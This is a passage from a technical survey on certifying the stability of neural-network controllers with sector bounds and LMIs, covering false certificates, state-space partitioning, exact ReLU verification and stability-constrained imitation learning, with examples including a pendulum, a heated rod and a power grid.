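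At a radius of 1, better intervals are enough. At 2, certification requires both better intervals and the link, and testing either one alone would have suggested that it was useless. At 4, everything fails because the real loop diverges from there.

If no destabilising gain has turned up and links do not help, the slower off-by-one constraint is the last thing to try.

### Certificates that look valid but are false

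A failed certificate costs time, whereas a false one may end up in a real machine. Four mistakes can produce one.

The sector may have the wrong centre. In the loop $x^+ = 1.2x - \tanh(x+1) + \tanh(1)$, the neuron rests at 1. The formula for a neuron that rests at zero gives $\alpha = \tanh(2)/2 \approx 0.482$ for a half-width of 2, and the LMI then appears to certify $|x| \le 2$. But a trajectory that starts at 1.5 moves to 1.575 and keeps growing. The true limit on the positive side is about 1.02. This mistake can be caught by running the actual network on many states and evaluating every neuron's sector inequality in terms of $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$, since any negative value means the sector is wrong. The code should also confirm that $x_* = Ax_* + Bu_*$ to within rounding error.

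The containment condition may be missing or wrong, as in the two-state loop whose $V$ fell at first and then rose. The ratio $W_i^1P^{-1}W_i^{1\top}/\delta_i^2$ must not exceed 1 for any first-layer neuron. Every other local assumption, such as the angle limit of the pendulum's gravity sector, needs the same check. The square is easy to omit. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2025) prints a containment condition with the half-width in place of its square. For the paper's half-widths of 2 and 40, this only makes the region smaller than necessary, but with a half-width of 0.1 the printed condition would let the state reach 0.32.

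Sampled intervals may remain in the code after the diagnosis, so it is safest to store the method that produced each interval along with its endpoints, and to refuse a certificate if any interval came from sampling. Maximising each pre-activation by gradient ascent from many starting states is a useful extra test. Any value it finds outside the interval proves the interval wrong, although the search can miss such values.

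Finally, the LMI may hold only within the solver's tolerance. The loop $x^+ = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(x)$ has a second equilibrium at about 4.9995, so no correct certificate can cover $|x| \le 5$. But with $P = 1/25$, as containment requires, and $\lambda = 0.025$, the largest eigenvalue of the decrease matrix is positive by just $7 \times 10^{-7}$, which a solver with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would accept. The eigenvalue is this small partly because $P$ is small, so rescaling the matrices to make $P$ about 1 gives a better measure of the margin. If the margin is still close to rounding error, the remedy is to shrink the region slightly and solve again.

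### Splitting the region of states

Neither tighter intervals nor a link between neurons helps the three-neuron loop, because its first two neurons rest at 1 and $-1$. When $x$ is large and positive, the first saturates and the second does not, but sectors for the whole region allow both to have their lowest gain at once. Beyond a radius of about 1.42, these sectors therefore allow the total gain to fall below 0.2.

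Cutting the region at $x = 0$ raises the lower bound on the total gain. For $0 \le x \le 4.5$, the first neuron's gain can still fall to 0.052, but the second neuron's gain stays above 0.391. The total gain stays above 0.21, compared with 0.05 for the uncut region. With $V = x^2$, the decrease LMI has a solution in each half, so the two cells certify a radius of 4.5, compared with the true radius of 4.82. Neither neuron in the two-neuron ReLU loop switches within a half, so the same cut also lets us certify that loop, which shrinking the region could not do.

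Each cell gets its own pre-activation intervals, sectors and multipliers. The sectors must be centred at the equilibrium, even in cells that do not contain it. All cells must share one $P$ so that $V$ does not jump when the state moves between cells. The containment LMIs must then keep the ellipsoid inside the union of the cells.

*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, December 2025) uses cells to prove a stronger property, contraction, for nonlinear plants in continuous time. A loop is contracting if the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially. A second neural network defines this distance through a state-dependent matrix $M(x)$.

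In each cell, the method recomputes bounds on the plant's derivatives, the controller's output and derivatives, and $M$ and its derivatives. The bounds on the controller's derivatives use each activation's local slope bounds, which are its smallest and largest slopes in that cell. Interval arithmetic combines these bounds into one symmetric matrix $G$, with upper bounds on the diagonal and the largest possible absolute values elsewhere. If $G$ has no positive eigenvalue, the contraction inequality holds throughout the cell. Otherwise, the method can cut the cell in half along every axis and try again.

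Davydov trained a controller for an inverted pendulum with this condition as the loss. Training started from $16^2 = 256$ cells and a tiny region that grew whenever the loss reached zero. After 20,000 epochs, the inequality held for angles up to 2.80 rad and angular velocities up to 5.33 rad/s.

This does not show that the whole box is a region of attraction. At an angle of 2.80 rad, any positive angular velocity carries the pendulum out of the box, and the paper gives no condition that keeps trajectories inside. Requiring them to start in a ball around the equilibrium, measured in the learned distance and lying inside the box, would provide one. The analysis also sets the contraction rate to zero for simplicity, so the inequality alone shows only that distances do not grow.

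Smaller cells cannot remove all the conservatism, because $G$ discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries. For example, the 3×3 matrix with $-1$ on the diagonal and $-0.6$ everywhere else has eigenvalues $-2.2$, $-0.4$ and $-0.4$. Replacing $-0.6$ with $+0.6$, as $G$ does, raises the largest eigenvalue to $0.2$, so the test fails even at a single point. The sign has no effect on the eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix, so this weakness could not appear with the pendulum, which has only two states.

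The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of states. Sixteen intervals per axis make 256 cells for the pendulum, 65,536 for the four-state car and almost 17 million for a plant with six states. Splitting only the cells that fail reduces the total, but each split still produces $2^n$ new cells for $n$ states. In Davydov's method, the cells are independent once the networks are fixed, so a computer can process them in parallel. With sector bounds, the cells are coupled because they share $P$, but one can find a candidate $P$ first and then solve for each cell's multipliers separately.

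### Exact ReLUs in each cell

If the activations are ReLUs, one can check the cells without using sectors. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a ReLU controller together with a Lyapunov function $V$ that may itself be a network. For each cell, an optimiser computes an upper bound on $V(x^+) - V(x)$, and the cell passes if the bound is negative. The optimisation problem encodes each ReLU exactly with mixed-integer constraints, using intervals from interval bound propagation. It relaxes only the plant's nonlinear dynamics, with linear bounds recomputed for each cell.

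A separate step derives a region of attraction from the verified cells. In discrete time the state can jump over the boundary of the verified region $X$, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli surround $X$ with a ring wide enough that no state in $X$ can jump past it in one step. They find the smallest value of $V$ on the ring and keep the states in $X$ where $V$ is below that value. A trajectory from this set cannot enter the ring, because $V$ would have to rise. They then verify further rings of cells around $X$, without retraining, until one fails.

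The experiments tried six kinds of Lyapunov function on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a circular path. The table gives the mean certified area over five runs for three of the six. PLNet is a network built to stay between two quadratic functions.

| Lyapunov function | pendulum, trained region | pendulum, expanded | vehicle, trained region | vehicle, expanded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
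| quadratic | 60.5 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| plain ReLU network | 40.1 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |

A more flexible $V$ is therefore not always better. On the vehicle, the quadratic function certified more than twice as much area as PLNet after expansion, and took 73 seconds in total compared with PLNet's 156. The pendulum is also an easy test case, since its motor can deliver 6 Nm and the gravity torque is at most 0.74 Nm. Both plants have only two states, so these times are weak evidence about larger plants.

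The experiments also show why a search for counterexamples cannot replace verification. Although training already used gradient steps to look for states where $V$ rises, the plain network on the pendulum still needed 5.4 rounds of training on average before it passed verification.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where the decrease in $V$ is too close to zero to verify reliably. Their proof therefore shows that the state reaches this neighbourhood, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. A local sector certificate works best in this neighbourhood, provided that no ReLU has an input of zero at the equilibrium. If the certificate's ellipsoid contains the excluded neighbourhood, the two proofs together establish convergence.

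### Training the controller to meet the condition

When no analysis can certify the loop, one can change the controller. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, train a network to copy an expert controller while enforcing the sector certificate. This is difficult because the decrease LMI is convex in $P$ and $\lambda$ only when the weights are fixed, and during training the weights are also variables that multiply $P$ and $\lambda$.

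They remove the products in two steps. They first write each neuron's output as the middle line of its sector plus a remainder:

$$w = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}\,v + \frac{\beta - \alpha}{2}\,z, \qquad |z| \le |v|.$$

All neurons then have the same sector, $[-1, 1]$, and a transformed weight matrix $\tilde N = f(N)$ absorbs the actual slopes. Next they replace the unknowns by $Q = \mathrm{diag}(P^{-1}, \Lambda^{-1})$, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and $L = \tilde N Q$. With $\mathcal{A} = \mathrm{diag}(A, 0)$ and $\mathcal{B} = \mathrm{diag}(B, I)$, the decrease condition becomes

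$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & (\mathcal{A}Q + \mathcal{B}L)^\top \\ \mathcal{A}Q + \mathcal{B}L & Q \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

This is linear in $Q$ and $L$, so a solver can search for the Lyapunov function, the multipliers and the transformed weights together. The solution then gives $\tilde N = LQ^{-1}$.

The condition is convex in the transformed weights $f(N)$ but not in the original weights $N$, because $f$ is nonlinear and the sector slopes also depend on the weights. Training therefore alternates between gradient steps on $N$ and a semidefinite program for $Q$ and $L$, with a growing penalty on the mismatch between $f(N)Q$ and $L$. The objective combines the imitation error with a term that favors a large ellipsoid.

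The relative weight of the two terms determines how much accuracy the controller loses. On a car with two layers of 10 tanh neurons, multiplying the weight on region size by five raised $\det(P^{-1})$ from 543 to 663, increasing the ellipsoid's volume by about 10%, but the simulated trajectories moved further from those of the expert, a model predictive controller. The network was over 30 times faster than the expert, taking about 0.012 seconds instead of 0.38 for 500 time steps. On a model aircraft, the networks had larger certified regions than their linear expert, and a larger region again came with less accurate imitation.

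Yin and colleagues also set all biases to zero to keep the equilibrium at the origin, a restriction they call "arguably an underuse of NNs". It is worst for ReLU networks.

The alternation makes $f(N)$ and $LQ^{-1}$ match only approximately. The reported runs stopped after 16 to 20 rounds, when the difference between the two had a norm of 0.17 for a pendulum and norms of 0.14 and 0.08 for the car. The LMI holds for $LQ^{-1}$, not for the weights the controller uses. This is the tolerance problem on a much larger scale. The remedy is to recompute the intervals and sectors from the final weights, then solve the ordinary certificate with those weights fixed. If that succeeds, the training residual no longer matters.

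### Keeping every training step stable

In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to controllers with memory, which can estimate states that the sensors do not measure. They train these controllers by reinforcement learning and move the weights back into a convex set of stabilising weights after every gradient step.

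The set comes from a simple inequality. Their LMI contains both $Q_1$ and its inverse $P$, which is not convex. For numbers, $(1 - \bar p q)^2 \ge 0$ implies

$$\frac1q \ge 2\bar p - \bar p^2 q,$$

and the right-hand side is linear in $q$. The matrix version replaces $P$ by such a lower bound around the previous solution $\bar P$. The new LMI is stricter than the original, so some stabilising weights fall outside the set, but every controller inside it is stable. The previous weights always remain feasible, so training can continue from any step.

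They compared this with ordinary policy gradient on six tasks, including a cart-pole, a vehicle and a 39-node power grid. The constrained controllers reached high rewards after the first few projections, and their simulated trajectories converged in all six tasks. Ordinary policy gradient produced diverging trajectories from some initial states in every task except the vehicle. The stability constraint therefore did not visibly reduce performance on these tasks, although the comparison includes no other method with a guarantee.

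The certificate uses global sectors, but it can still work for unstable plants because the controller has a linear path around its neurons. The projection takes the most computation. Its number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons and memory states, and solver time usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the network can make a projection about 64 times slower, but this affects only training.

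*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* avoids the stricter LMI for linear plants by using a different change of variables. The resulting convex condition is equivalent to the original one and doesn't need a previous solution. The controllers must allow neurons to feed into one another within a time step.

### A heated rod and a power grid

Biazetto and colleagues apply the imitation method to a reaction–diffusion equation, which can describe, for example, the temperature along a rod that generates its own heat. The controller acts only at one end. The equation has infinitely many modes. Two are unstable in their example, and the network controls a model with just those two. After training, they use a further LMI to check that the neglected modes cannot destabilise the loop.

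With a required exponential decay rate of 5, the controller passed. Lowering the rate to 0.01 gave a larger region, but the check on the neglected modes failed. Adding one stable mode to the training model and requiring a rate of 0.1 fixed this. The region was still larger than with a rate of 5, but the guaranteed decay was much slower. The networks took about 0.01 milliseconds per control action, roughly a thousandth of the time taken by the model predictive controller they imitated.

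One inequality in the printed theorem cannot hold, because it requires a positive semidefinite matrix to be negative. The paper's algorithm instead checks a combined condition, in which negative terms can outweigh that matrix, so the algorithm is the better starting point for anyone reusing the method.

Kamal and colleagues train their wind-turbine controllers to imitate an expert, a linear program that computes the smallest control effort that keeps the grid frequency within its limits for each sampled disturbance. The program requires the disturbance in advance, whereas the trained network receives only the state. They test the controllers in a detailed simulation of a 33-node grid and report frequency deviations "close to predefined safety limits" when several turbines act together.

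The stability condition omits the disturbance, so the certificate cannot prove that the frequency stays within its limits. A lasting change in load can also move the equilibrium, and the certificate then needs new offset sectors or slope bounds.
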